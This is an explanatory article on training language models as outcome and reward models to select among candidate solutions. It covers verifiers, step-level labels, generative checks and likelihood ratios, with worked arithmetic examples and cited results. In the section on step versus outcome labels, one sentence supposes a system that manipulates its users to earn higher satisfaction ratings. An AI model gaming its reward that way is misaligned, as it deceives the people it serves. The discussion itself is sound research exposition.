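# Finetuned language models as outcome and reward models for selecting sequences

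## What it means to score a sequence by its outcome

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Most people use one to write answers, essays or code, but with some extra training it can also score them. For example, it can take a maths problem and a worked solution and return a number for how likely the solution is to be right. Someone who needs one good solution can then generate a hundred and keep the one with the highest score. Researchers have applied this method to school arithmetic, repairs of faulty software, and research plans that nobody has carried out yet.

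A *sequence* is an ordered series of pieces of text or of actions, and a *candidate* is a sequence being considered for selection. The *target outcome* is the result the selected sequence is meant to bring about, such as a correct answer or a repaired program. A language model called the *generator* writes n candidates. A second language model, the *outcome model*, is trained to estimate the probability that a candidate reaches the target outcome, and it scores each one. A rule then picks one of the candidates. The usual rule picks the one with the highest score, and the procedure is then called *best-of-n*.

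The case for scoring sequences by outcome is mostly arithmetic. If a generator solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. A perfect scorer would reach that 87% by picking a right attempt whenever there was one, while picking at random would leave the success rate at 40%. A real scorer falls between those figures depending on how good it is, though a bad enough one can fall below 40%.

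### From next-token prediction to a score

The generator and the outcome model both rely on next-word prediction. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by giving a probability to each possible next word. More precisely, the model predicts *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. After "So long and thanks for", the model in the book's example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

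The probability of a longer string comes from multiplication. If the first draw gives "all", the model in the same example puts 0.77 on "the" as the token after it, so "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, about 0.34. For a text *y* of *T* tokens that follows a prompt *x*, the general formula is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens of *y* before the one at position *t*. This product is the *likelihood* of the text. It shrinks fast. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, put the sentence "I want English food" through a very simple model that looks back only one word, and get 0.000031. Software therefore adds up the logarithms of the probabilities, which comes to the same thing without the vanishing numbers.

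Selection needs candidates that differ, and random sampling makes them differ. A setting called *temperature* controls how much. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* shows its effect on the same four words. The probability of "all" is 0.95 at temperature 0.1, 0.44 at temperature 1, and 0.27 at temperature 10, where the four words are almost equally likely. At temperature 0 the generator would write the same solution every time, so there would be nothing to choose between.

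A model gets its probabilities from *pretraining*. A training program runs the model over an enormous amount of text, checks how much probability it gave to the token that came next at each position, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 0.44 on the right token gives a penalty of 0.82, while 0.95 gives only 0.05. *Finetuning* means training a pretrained model further on new, usually much narrower, data.

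An outcome model is finetuned on finished sequences, each with an *outcome label* that is usually 1 if the sequence reached the target outcome and 0 if it did not. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), an early example of the method, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning still got a 1. Finetuning trains the model to give high probabilities of success to sequences labelled 1 and low probabilities to the rest. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses one of the simplest ways to do this. It adds the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after the problem and solution, finetunes the model to continue with the right word, and then uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

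An outcome model's score estimates the probability that a solution is correct, while the solution's likelihood under the generator is the probability that the generator would write exactly that string. A correct solution with unusual wording has a very low likelihood but should score near 1.

Actions fit the same frame. An *agent* is a language model that can call other programs, a search engine for instance, and the technical change is small, as Jurafsky and Martin explain: the available actions join the set of tokens that the model can produce. A *trajectory* is the record of what the agent did and what it observed after each action. *E-valuator* (2025) writes a complete one as

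$$H_T = (o_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T)$$

where $o_0$ is the user's request, each *a* is an action and each later *o* is the observation that followed. The label *Y* is 1 if the final output is correct and 0 if not. An outcome model for agents estimates the probability that *Y* = 1 given $H_T$.

### Four answers to one problem

Cobbe and colleagues print the following problem with four solutions from language models of two sizes: A kennel keeps 3 German Shepherds and 2 bulldogs. A German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and a bulldog eats 3. How much food do the dogs need in a week? This example treats the four solutions as samples from one generator. The working and answers below are real, but the scores are hypothetical.

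| Candidate | Working | Answer (kg) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 7 = 35; 2 × 7 = 14; 35 + 14 | 49 | 0.08 |
| B | 5 × 3 = 15; 3 × 2 = 6; 15 + 6 = 21; 21 × 7 | 147 | 0.91 |
| C | 5 × 7 = 35; 3 × 7 = 21; 35 + 21 | 56 | 0.62 |
| D | 3 × 5 = 15; 2 × 3 = 6; 15 + 6 = 21; 21 × 7 | 147 | 0.87 |

Best-of-n picks B, and 147 is right.

Candidate C does every sum correctly but counts only one dog of each breed. An outcome model that responded more to tidy working than to the number of dogs might give it 0.95, and the rule would then return 56 with nothing to indicate the error. A rule that adds up the scores of all candidates sharing an answer would instead return 147, which has a total of 1.78 against 0.95 for 56.

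Real scorers make errors of this size. Zhang and colleagues print scores from a conventional outcome model, which outputs a probability of correctness directly. One problem asks how many pounds of butter a baker needs for a week of croissants, at a quarter of a pound per dozen and four dozen a day. The solution correctly calculates 28 dozen for the week but forgets to multiply by the quarter of a pound, so it answers 28 instead of 7. It scored 0.9999, which almost no other candidate could beat in best-of-n selection. On a different problem, a correct answer scored 0.0399. The paper presents these cases to show the advantages of another scorer, which writes out its checking before giving a verdict, so they don't show how often a conventional model makes errors this large.

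### Outcomes, comparisons and programs

A *reward model* is any finetuned language model that gives a sequence a number for ranking, so an outcome model used for selection is one kind of reward model. The most common kind learns from comparisons instead. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the model learns to give the chosen response the higher score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard mathematics, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a judge prefers the response with score $r_1$ is

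$$\sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give 0.73, as do scores of 102 and 101. A score learned this way can rank the responses to one prompt, but it has no meaning by itself. If all four kennel solutions had been wrong, a comparison-trained model would still have ranked one of them first. An outcome model is trained on sequences that are labeled individually, so it could in principle have given all four a low score, and a cautious user could then have declined to pick any.

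Annotators can also prefer a response that is false. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an item, adapted from a public preference dataset, about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. Annotators preferred the false claim that Americans call all processed foods in bottles smoothies because the alternative was just "Yes". Such data can still be useful for training, since the model only has to learn which response is better, but they are poor evidence that a high-scoring response is correct.

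Lambert warns that the literature uses the term "outcome reward model" loosely. Some authors reserve it for models that predict correctness at every token of a solution, while others use it for any scorer that predicts correctness. Other models are trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. Lambert counts these as comparison models because the training depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score is not a probability of success even though the labels come from outcomes.

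A *programmatic check* uses a program instead of a learned scorer. The program compares the final answer with a stored one or runs a *unit test*, a small piece of code that runs the software and checks the result. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) distinguishes training a model against a learned judge from training it against a program. A deterministic program always returns the same result for the same input, and fluent prose does not influence that result.

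A programmatic check can still be wrong. In *SWE-RM*, a study of scorers for software agents, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) point out that unit tests from real code repositories are often too specific, and that some have nothing to do with the fault in question. A pass-or-fail test also cannot rank two repairs that both pass. These flaws carry over into learned scorers because outcome labels often come from programmatic checks. Shum and colleagues, for example, labelled their agents' trajectories by running tests and then finetuned a model on the labels. A model trained this way learns the tests' mistakes and also makes new ones.

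### When a learned scorer is worth having

There is little reason to use a model to estimate the result of a reliable check that is easy to run when choosing a sequence. Learned scorers are meant for cases where no such check is available.

Sometimes a program cannot check an answer. The arithmetic problems used to train an outcome model come with an answer key, but a new problem from a user does not. The outcome model applies some of what it learned from problems with known answers to problems without them.

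Sometimes an outcome can be checked, but the check takes too much work. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that running code to test a repair can require a separate set-up for every case. Scorers that only read the repair avoid this set-up, but they are less reliable and sometimes respond to the code's style rather than to whether it works. Checks in AI research take even more work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) notes that testing a promising idea takes a great deal of labour and computing, and describes a system, built around a finetuned GPT-4.1, that predicts which of two ideas will do better.

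Sometimes the action has not happened yet, so there is no result to check. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, finetuned fairly small models to compare two research ideas before anyone runs an experiment. Systems that propose ideas automatically can produce hundreds for a single goal, far more than a laboratory can try, and a scorer could shorten the list. The training data are pairs of ideas, labeled by which idea got better measured results on a shared benchmark rather than by which one people preferred.

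A careful enough reader can tell whether a solution to the kennel problem is right from the problem and the solution alone. A description of a research idea isn't enough to determine how well the idea will do, because that also depends on the data, the quality of the code, and some luck. For many ideas, even the best possible scorer would be far from certain.

### Three open questions

Good scores should rank candidates correctly, so that higher-scoring ones succeed more often. They should also be *calibrated*, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that candidates with a score of 0.9 succeed about nine times in ten. A scorer can do well on an average candidate and still fail when used for selection, because best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, and errors like the one about butter produce very high scores.

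An *ensemble* combines the scores that several reward models give the same sequence, for instance by averaging them. If one model gives the 56-kilogram answer 0.95 and four others give it 0.1, the average is 0.27 and the error does no harm. If all five make the same mistake, averaging doesn't correct it. How much an ensemble helps therefore depends on how much its members' errors overlap.

An outcome model's scores may not reflect what causes the outcome. The model learns from sequences that somebody chose and from what followed, and *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) explains that different causal processes can produce the same predictive probabilities. Suppose that skilled programmers write longer explanations and also repair more faults. Long explanations will then be correlated with success in the training data, and the model may score them highly,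 although adding paragraphs to a bad repair does not fix the program. Such scores may still be adequate for sorting finished work by its likely quality, but someone choosing an action to bring about a result needs to know what the action itself would do.

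## Training a language model to predict outcomes

Later work on outcome models mostly starts from the recipe that Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021. Their problems came from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic each. They used about 7,500 of these for training, as follows:

1. Finetune a language model on the problems and their written solutions for two *epochs*, or passes through the data. This is the generator.
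2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem at temperature 0.7. Label a solution 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Train a second language model on the labelled solutions for one epoch. This is the outcome model, which Cobbe and colleagues call a verifier.

Sampling yields about 750,000 labelled solutions without hand grading. The generator is trained for only two epochs because, with more training, its single best guess keeps improving but its samples grow more alike, and the chance that at least one of 100 is right starts to fall. The outcome model improved when it started from the finetuned generator instead of the original pretrained model, and when it kept training on next-token prediction while learning to predict outcomes.

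A generator with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), paired with an outcome model of the same size that picked from 100 solutions, slightly outperformed a finetuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Adding the outcome model improved performance roughly as much as making the generator 30 times larger would. However, on a rough count of parameters used per token, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes about seven times as much computation as one answer from the large one. The outcome model didn't help when the training set was small. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognise the right answers before it learned anything general about right reasoning.

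By default, their outcome model gave a score after every token and was trained to predict the solution's final label each time. A version that scored only the complete solution learned faster at first, but it soon began to *overfit*, or fit quirks of the training data that don't carry over to new problems, and it ended up performing worse. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, mostly closed the gap. Scoring every token therefore seems to have helped mainly by limiting overfitting.

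Other results suggest that the outcome model checked solutions fairly superficially. A large generator with a small outcome model did much better than a small generator with a large one, and Cobbe and colleagues infer from the success of small outcome models that such models may rely on coarse cues. The share of problems solved also rose with the number of candidate solutions only up to about 400, then fell. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that scores very highly.

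### Three ways to produce the score

A language model's last layer produces a raw number, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities. Outcome models differ in which logits they use and what they train those logits on.

The most direct design adds a *scalar head*, a small component that produces a single logit *z* for the sequence. The score is $r = \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Training minimises the *binary cross-entropy*

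$$L = -\left[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right]$$

where *y* is the outcome label. In the kennel problem, candidate B (147 kilograms, correct) had a score of 0.91, which corresponds to a logit of 2.31. Candidate C (56 kilograms, wrong) had 0.62, or a logit of 0.49. The loss is −log 0.91 = 0.09 for B and −log 0.38 = 0.97 for C, so C contributes ten times as much and training mostly lowers C's score. Cobbe and colleagues actually used the squared difference between score and label, and found that cross-entropy made almost no difference.

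In the version that scores every token, the loss averages over tokens that all carry the same label. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that this makes the training signal noisy. The opening of a failed solution gets the label 0 even if the mistake comes only in the last line.

A pairwise design uses the Bradley–Terry model and trains on one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem, with scores $r_c$ and $r_w$:

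$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_w)$$

If B and C have scores of 2.31 and 0.49, the difference is 1.82, the modelled probability that B is better is 0.86, and the loss is 0.15. As with any Bradley–Terry model, the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so neither score can be read as a probability of success. If all 100 solutions to a hard problem are wrong, there are no pairs to train on, whereas a scalar head could have used the solutions as 100 examples of failure.

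The last design is the "Yes" or "No" question introduced earlier, which needs no new component. The score compares the logits of the two words:

$$r = \frac{\exp(\ell_{\text{yes}})}{\exp(\ell_{\text{yes}}) + \exp(\ell_{\text{no}})}$$

With logits of 3.1 for "Yes" and 2.0 for "No", the score is 22.2 / (22.2 + 7.4) = 0.75. Zhang and colleagues don't normalise over these two tokens. They use the plain probability of "Yes", which is lower if other tokens have some probability. If those tokens add another 7.4 to the denominator, the plain probability is 0.60.

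The normalised score equals $\sigma(\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})$, so it is mathematically equivalent to the output of a scalar head whose logit is the difference between the model's existing "Yes" and "No" logits. Unlike a newly added head, which starts from random weights, it starts with some ability from pretraining to predict when "Yes" is the right word.

### Writing out a check before judging

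All three designs can score a solution in a single reading, which is cheap but leaves little room for working anything out. Zhang and colleagues also trained a *generative verifier* that writes a check of each step before it answers "Yes" or "No". Different checks of the same solution can reach different verdicts, so the score is an average over *K* of them, usually 32:

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i)$$

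Here *x* is the problem, *y* the solution and $v_i$ the *i*-th written check.

One test problem concerns two streaming services that cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution treats $10 as the price of both services together, so it arrives at $8 instead of $16. A conventional scalar model gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the correct total of $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

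To train such a model, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, write checks of up to 16 right and 16 wrong solutions to each of about 7,200 GSM8K problems. They threw out checks that reached the wrong verdict, but a worthless check still reaches the right verdict half the time by luck. They therefore also showed Gemini another solution with the correct final answer while it wrote each check. The finished verifier never sees such a solution. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on checks written with this help picked a correct solution for 91.7% of the test problems, compared with 87.8% when the checks were written without it.

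Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the GSM8K test problems in one attempt, and 93.4% when a 9-billion-parameter generative verifier chose among 16 attempts. On MATH, a set of much harder competition problems that the verifier had not trained on, choosing among 32 attempts raised the figure from 28% to 44.6%. The verifier's advantage over a scalar model is smaller than these gains over a single attempt, and tends to grow with difficulty. The verifier reached 91.1% against the scalar model's 90.6% on a test of elementary maths, and 56.1% against 53.0% on college maths. When it answered "Yes" or "No" without writing anything first, it did about as well as the scalar model or slightly better, so most of its advantage came from the written checks rather than the answer format.

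The checks take a lot of compute. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) counts N(1 + M) long pieces of text for N candidates with M checks each. For 16 candidates and 32 checks of each, that is 528 pieces of text, while a scalar model needs only the 16 solutions and one quick pass over each.

A written check can also repeat the error in a plausible solution, or get its own arithmetic wrong. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, try to prevent both by making the scorer an agent that can run Python code. The agent checks each solution twice. In the forward pass, it starts from the facts in the problem and checks whether each step follows from the last. In the backward pass, it starts from the final answer and checks whether that answer meets all the conditions in the problem. In each pass, the agent plans its checks, carries them out, and ends with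 "True" or "False". The score is the probability of "True".

They finetuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 15,000 example checks that had reached the right verdict. They then used reinforcement learning on another 50,000 samples. The model wrote several checks of the same solution, each check received +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and training made checks with right verdicts more likely.

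Choosing among 128 candidates, the agent got 79.0% of 500 MATH problems right. Zhang, Fu and colleagues emphasise that this is 25.2 percentage points higher than a leading outcome-level reward model, but that comparison favours the agent. They used the reward model off the shelf, without training it on the same data, and a larger one in their table, with 70 billion parameters, did slightly better at 55.4%. A more informative comparison is with Qwen3-4B, which reached 72.4% as a scorer that reasons in text, before any of the new training. The agent design and training together added 6.6 points.

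On GSM8K, a model that scores individual steps still beat the agent, 95.4% to 93.3%. On a 2024 competition with 30 problems, the agent beat the same model 53.3% to 46.7%, a difference of two problems. The full two-way check averages 8,349 tokens, compared with 2,560 for the base model, so scoring 128 candidates for one problem takes about a million tokens.

### Labels on outcomes and labels on steps

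An outcome label shows that a solution failed but not where. The alternative is to label each step, and a scorer trained on step labels is called a *process reward model*. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of label on GSM8K in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Their annotators read each solution next to a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. After cleaning, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Outcome labels needed only a program that compares two numbers, so they could label 96 solutions per problem.

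The extra work of labelling each step improved the results only slightly. When the scorers chose from 96 candidates, the final answer was wrong on 14.8% of test problems with outcome labels and 14.1% with step labels. Annotators then checked the reasoning behind the correct answers and found errors in 4.4% of cases with outcome labels and 3.5% with step labels. The difference in reasoning errors is well within the noise, since the 4.4% would be 0.6% if both annotators had to see the error and 8.3% if one was enough.

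Uesato and colleagues also found a likely reason for the tie. The outcome-trained model's predictions for individual steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels used to train it only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for the model than working out the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues had similarly seen an outcome model give a low score to a solution with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

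This depends on wrong reasoning rarely leading to right answers, but even in arithmetic it sometimes does. Uesato and colleagues show a solution that includes the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still reaches the correct answer of 12 face masks. They expect the problem to be worse outside maths, where bad behaviour can help to produce a good outcome. For example, a system that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

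Step labels did much better on harder problems and with far more data. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. To make the labels more informative, they mostly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current best model. The final model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. Ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82, and if one of them drops to 0.3, the product is 0.25. As a side effect, the score penalises long solutions, so twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67.

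The step-trained model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, while an outcome-trained model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 problems from newly released exams, the step-trained model got 72.9%, the outcome-trained model got 63.8%, and taking the most common answer got 61.3%. The outcome-trained model did worse than the most common answer in calculus, chemistry and physics, so its overall lead came from competition maths.

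The two models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with smaller models and identical solutions. Their large step-trained model supplied the labels in place of human annotators. Training on step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large model, which could reject a right answer with bad reasoning, were second best, and labels based only on the final answer were worst. Right answers reached by bad reasoning therefore harm training somewhat, but knowing where the error is helps even without them. On hard problems nearly every solution contains a mistake, so another outcome label of 0 adds little information.

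Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues saw no advantage for step labels over outcome labels because they worked at a smaller scale. In Lightman and colleagues' own data, a small number of step labels also worked about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and step labels did better only when there were more of them. Their explanation seems plausible, though their harder problems probably also contributed.

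Step labels can miss a failed solution, because every step can be valid without the solution making progress toward an answer. Early in the project, Lightman and colleagues' annotators spent much of their time on such solutions. Step labels also require people who understand the task. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a program can measure a finished layout's power use and area, but judging each design decision takes an expert. They recommend outcome labels when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and step labels otherwise.

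Step labels can be made without annotators. *Math-Shepherd*, a baseline in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025), samples 8 continuations from each intermediate step and labels the step by whether they reach the right answer. With 15 solutions per problem and five intermediate steps in each, that means 600 continuations per problem. The result is an outcome label for an unfinished solution, so a wrong step gets a good label if the generator often corrects it later. Such labels may be useful for deciding which unfinished solution to continue. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues that ordinary reward models can fail to account for whether an unfinished solution is likely to reach the right answer.

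Agents give designers another reason to rely on outcomes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so step labels for agents have to come from the eventual outcome. Step labels also don't guarantee a good scorer. In the comparison by Zhang, Fu and colleagues, five step-level models that chose among the same 128 MATH candidates got between 31.0% and 70.2% right.

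### Scalar and generative scorers on the same data

Most comparisons between designs change several things at once, such as the base model, the training data and the amount of computation. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) held the base model and training data fixed. Their task was *autoformalization*, translating a problem from ordinary language into logical formulas for a solver program. A faulty translation can still run. If it has "less than" where the problem has "more than", the solver may report that a solution exists, as it would for the right translation. They labeled each translation by having a solver check whether it was logically equivalent to a reference. The scorer had to predict this label without seeing the reference.

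They measured the scorers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good translation scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Score | Labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised probability of "Yes" | Whole translation | 0.983 |
| New two-class head | Whole translation | 0.92 |
| Lowest score of any step | Outcome labels | 0.827 |
| Lowest score of any step | Step labels | 0.633 |

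Judging the translation as a whole made more difference here than the "Yes" and "No" format, which added about 0.06. Step labels did poorly, the reverse of what Lightman and colleagues found in maths. Part of the reason may be that a translation can omit a condition without any single line being wrong. The score also depends heavily on how the step scores are combined.

The gain from the "Yes" and "No" format is harder to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' maths results, where the format alone made little difference. The amount of data may explain this. Zhang and colleagues had as many as 230,000 solutions to train on, and their scalar model used the logit of a token already in the vocabulary. Singh and colleagues had to train a new head, and their main training set had only 2,591 translations. Singh and colleagues also found that the internal states of the weaker step-level scorers contained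 much more information about the errors than the scores did, so the heads had not learned to turn that information into a good score.

The scorer had a high AUROC but improved selection only modestly. Singh and colleagues had eight language models write five translations for each problem in nine sets of reasoning problems. A single translation led to the right final answer 66% of the time, and the scorer's choice among five did so 73% of the time. A majority vote among three translations also reached 73%, and a vote among all five did slightly better. A perfect choice among the five would have reached 81%. AUROC was measured across translations of different problems, while selection requires telling apart the candidates for one problem. The scorer had also trained on errors that leave the solver's verdict unchanged, and avoiding such an error doesn't always change the final answer.

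## Using likelihoods as scores

Any language model can score a candidate by the probability it assigns to the candidate's text, without the labelled outcomes needed to train an outcome model. Papers use the word "likelihood" for several different scores, most of which are not the probability that a candidate will succeed.

| Probability | Where it comes from | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
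| $p(\text{sequence})$ | The generator | The generator often writes this sequence |
| $p(\text{sequence} \mid \text{success})$ | A model finetuned only on successful sequences | The sequence is common among successes |
| $p(\text{success} \mid \text{sequence})$ | An outcome model | The sequence usually succeeds |
| $p(\text{reference answer} \mid \text{reasoning})$ | A language model and a known right answer | The reasoning makes the right answer likely |
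| $p(\text{question} \mid \text{answer})$ | A model that predicts the question from the candidate | The candidate points back to this question |

All five also depend on the problem, which the table omits where it is obvious. Selecting a sequence requires $p(\text{success} \mid \text{sequence})$. The probability of "Yes" after a question about correctness estimates this quantity, even though it is also a token likelihood.

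Selecting answers by the generator's own likelihood can be no better than choosing at random. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, tested this method on GSM8K problems for which 32 samples included both right and wrong answers. Choosing by likelihood gave a right answer 63.1% of the time, and choosing at random 63.8%. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, choosing by likelihood was right 75.7% of the time, and choosing at random 56.1%. Wrong attempts at Countdown often run long as the model tries one idea after another, and long strings tend to have low likelihoods, which may explain some of the difference.

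### From likelihood to success by Bayes' rule

Suppose someone finetunes a copy of the generator on successful sequences only. The copy's likelihoods then approximate $p(\text{sequence} \mid \text{success})$, which looks like a measure of quality. Bayes' rule shows what else it contains. For a problem *x* and a sequence *y*,

$$p(y \mid x, \text{success}) = \frac{p(\text{success} \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)}{p(\text{success} \mid x)}$$

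The denominator is the generator's overall success rate on the problem, so it is the same for every candidate. The numerator multiplies the sequence's probability of success by how often the generator writes it, so a common sequence can score higher than a rarer one that is more likely to succeed.

Take a generator that can write only three sequences:

| Sequence | $p(\text{sequence})$ | Success rate | Product | $p(\text{sequence} \mid \text{success})$ | Divided by $p(\text{sequence})$ |
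|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 3.00 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 1.00 |

The products add up to 0.30, the overall success rate, and dividing each by 0.30 gives $p(\text{sequence} \mid \text{success})$. A has the highest value, even though it fails four times in five. Dividing these values by $p(\text{sequence})$ removes the effect of frequency and ranks B first. Multiplying the last column by 0.30 gives back the success rates of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3.

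The success rates add up to 1.4, which is fine because several sequences can all be good. But the likelihoods of all possible strings must add up to 1, so a good sequence has a lower likelihood if there are many other good ones.

Finetuning on successes is still a sensible way to improve a generator. If the generator in the example learned the new probabilities exactly and sampled from them, its success rate would rise from 30% to 44%. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. When there is a single choice, the relative gain equals the variance of the options' success rates divided by the square of their mean, here 0.042 / 0.09, or 47%. The gain is tiny when the options are about equally good. In Russo's example, two equally common options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and conditioning on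 success raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeating the process converges to an optimal way of choosing actions in a broad class of problems. In the three-sequence example, a second round would raise B to 61%. After only one round, however, someone who picked the sequence with the highest likelihood under the finetuned model would pick A and succeed 20% of the time, which is worse than picking at random.

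### Log-ratio scores

Rearranging Bayes' rule gives a score that does work in principle:

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x, \text{success})}{p(y \mid x)} = \log p(\text{success} \mid x, y) - \log p(\text{success} \mid x)$$

The left side is the log-likelihood under the model finetuned on successes minus the log-likelihood under the original generator. For a single problem, this difference ranks candidates by their probability of success. It can't be used to compare candidates from different problems, because the last term is higher for easier problems.

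Scoring a solution by the difference between two models' log-likelihoods requires both to be precise. Suppose a 300-token solution has a log-likelihood of about −150 under both models. Doubling its probability of success, from 0.4 to 0.8, should change the difference by only 0.69. An error of half a percent in either log-likelihood would be about as large. An outcome model avoids this problem because it estimates the probability of success directly.

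*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) also leads to a log-ratio score. It trains a generator on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without first building a separate reward model. The trained generator then defines an *implicit reward*,

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the same model before training, and $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. Training puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose that training raises the likelihood of a chosen response from 0.01 to 0.02 and lowers that of the rejected one from 0.05 to 0.025. With $\beta = 1$, the rewards are 0.69 and −0.69, which gives the chosen response an 80% probability of being preferred. The plain likelihoods would still put the rejected response first.

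A model can therefore learn to rank responses that it cannot write. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, although the trained model it was computed from generated no valid routes. An explicit reward model with a scalar head distinguished them 98.0% of the time.

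Implicit rewards are much more sensitive to wording than explicit ones. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model was still perfect, but the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had lowered the implicit rewards of agreeing paraphrases relative to disagreeing ones. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising one token's probability lowers the probability of others, including synonyms. An explicit model scores an internal representation of the response, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

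The difference was smaller in a more realistic test, in which Razin and colleagues trained six pairs of models on general chat data:

| Test data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit models did better on chat, but the implicit rewards did better on maths and code. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had found that implicit rewards consistently do worse than explicit ones. The newer results suggest that whether they do worse depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Razin and colleagues don't have an explanation for the reversal.

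### Length, synonyms and scoring backwards

Even without finetuning, likelihoods depend on things that have little to do with quality, such as length. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.8 for each token has a likelihood of 0.107. A forty-token answer with 0.9 for each token has a likelihood of only 0.015, although each token was more predictable. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens reverses the order, but then padding an answer with predictable text can improve its score.

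Synonyms are a separate problem. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that "computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability even when they mean the same thing. A correct option in a multiple-choice test can lose because the model puts much of its probability on other wordings that aren't among the options. Their remedy is to reweight each option by how likely it is in that kind of task before the model sees the particular question. This is another log-ratio:

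$$\log \frac{p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{p(\text{answer})} = \log \frac{p(\text{question} \mid \text{answer})}{p(\text{question})}$$

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule when both probabilities on the left are for the same kind of task. Because the question is fixed, ranking answers by their likelihood, corrected for how common each answer is, gives the same order as ranking them by how well they predict the question.

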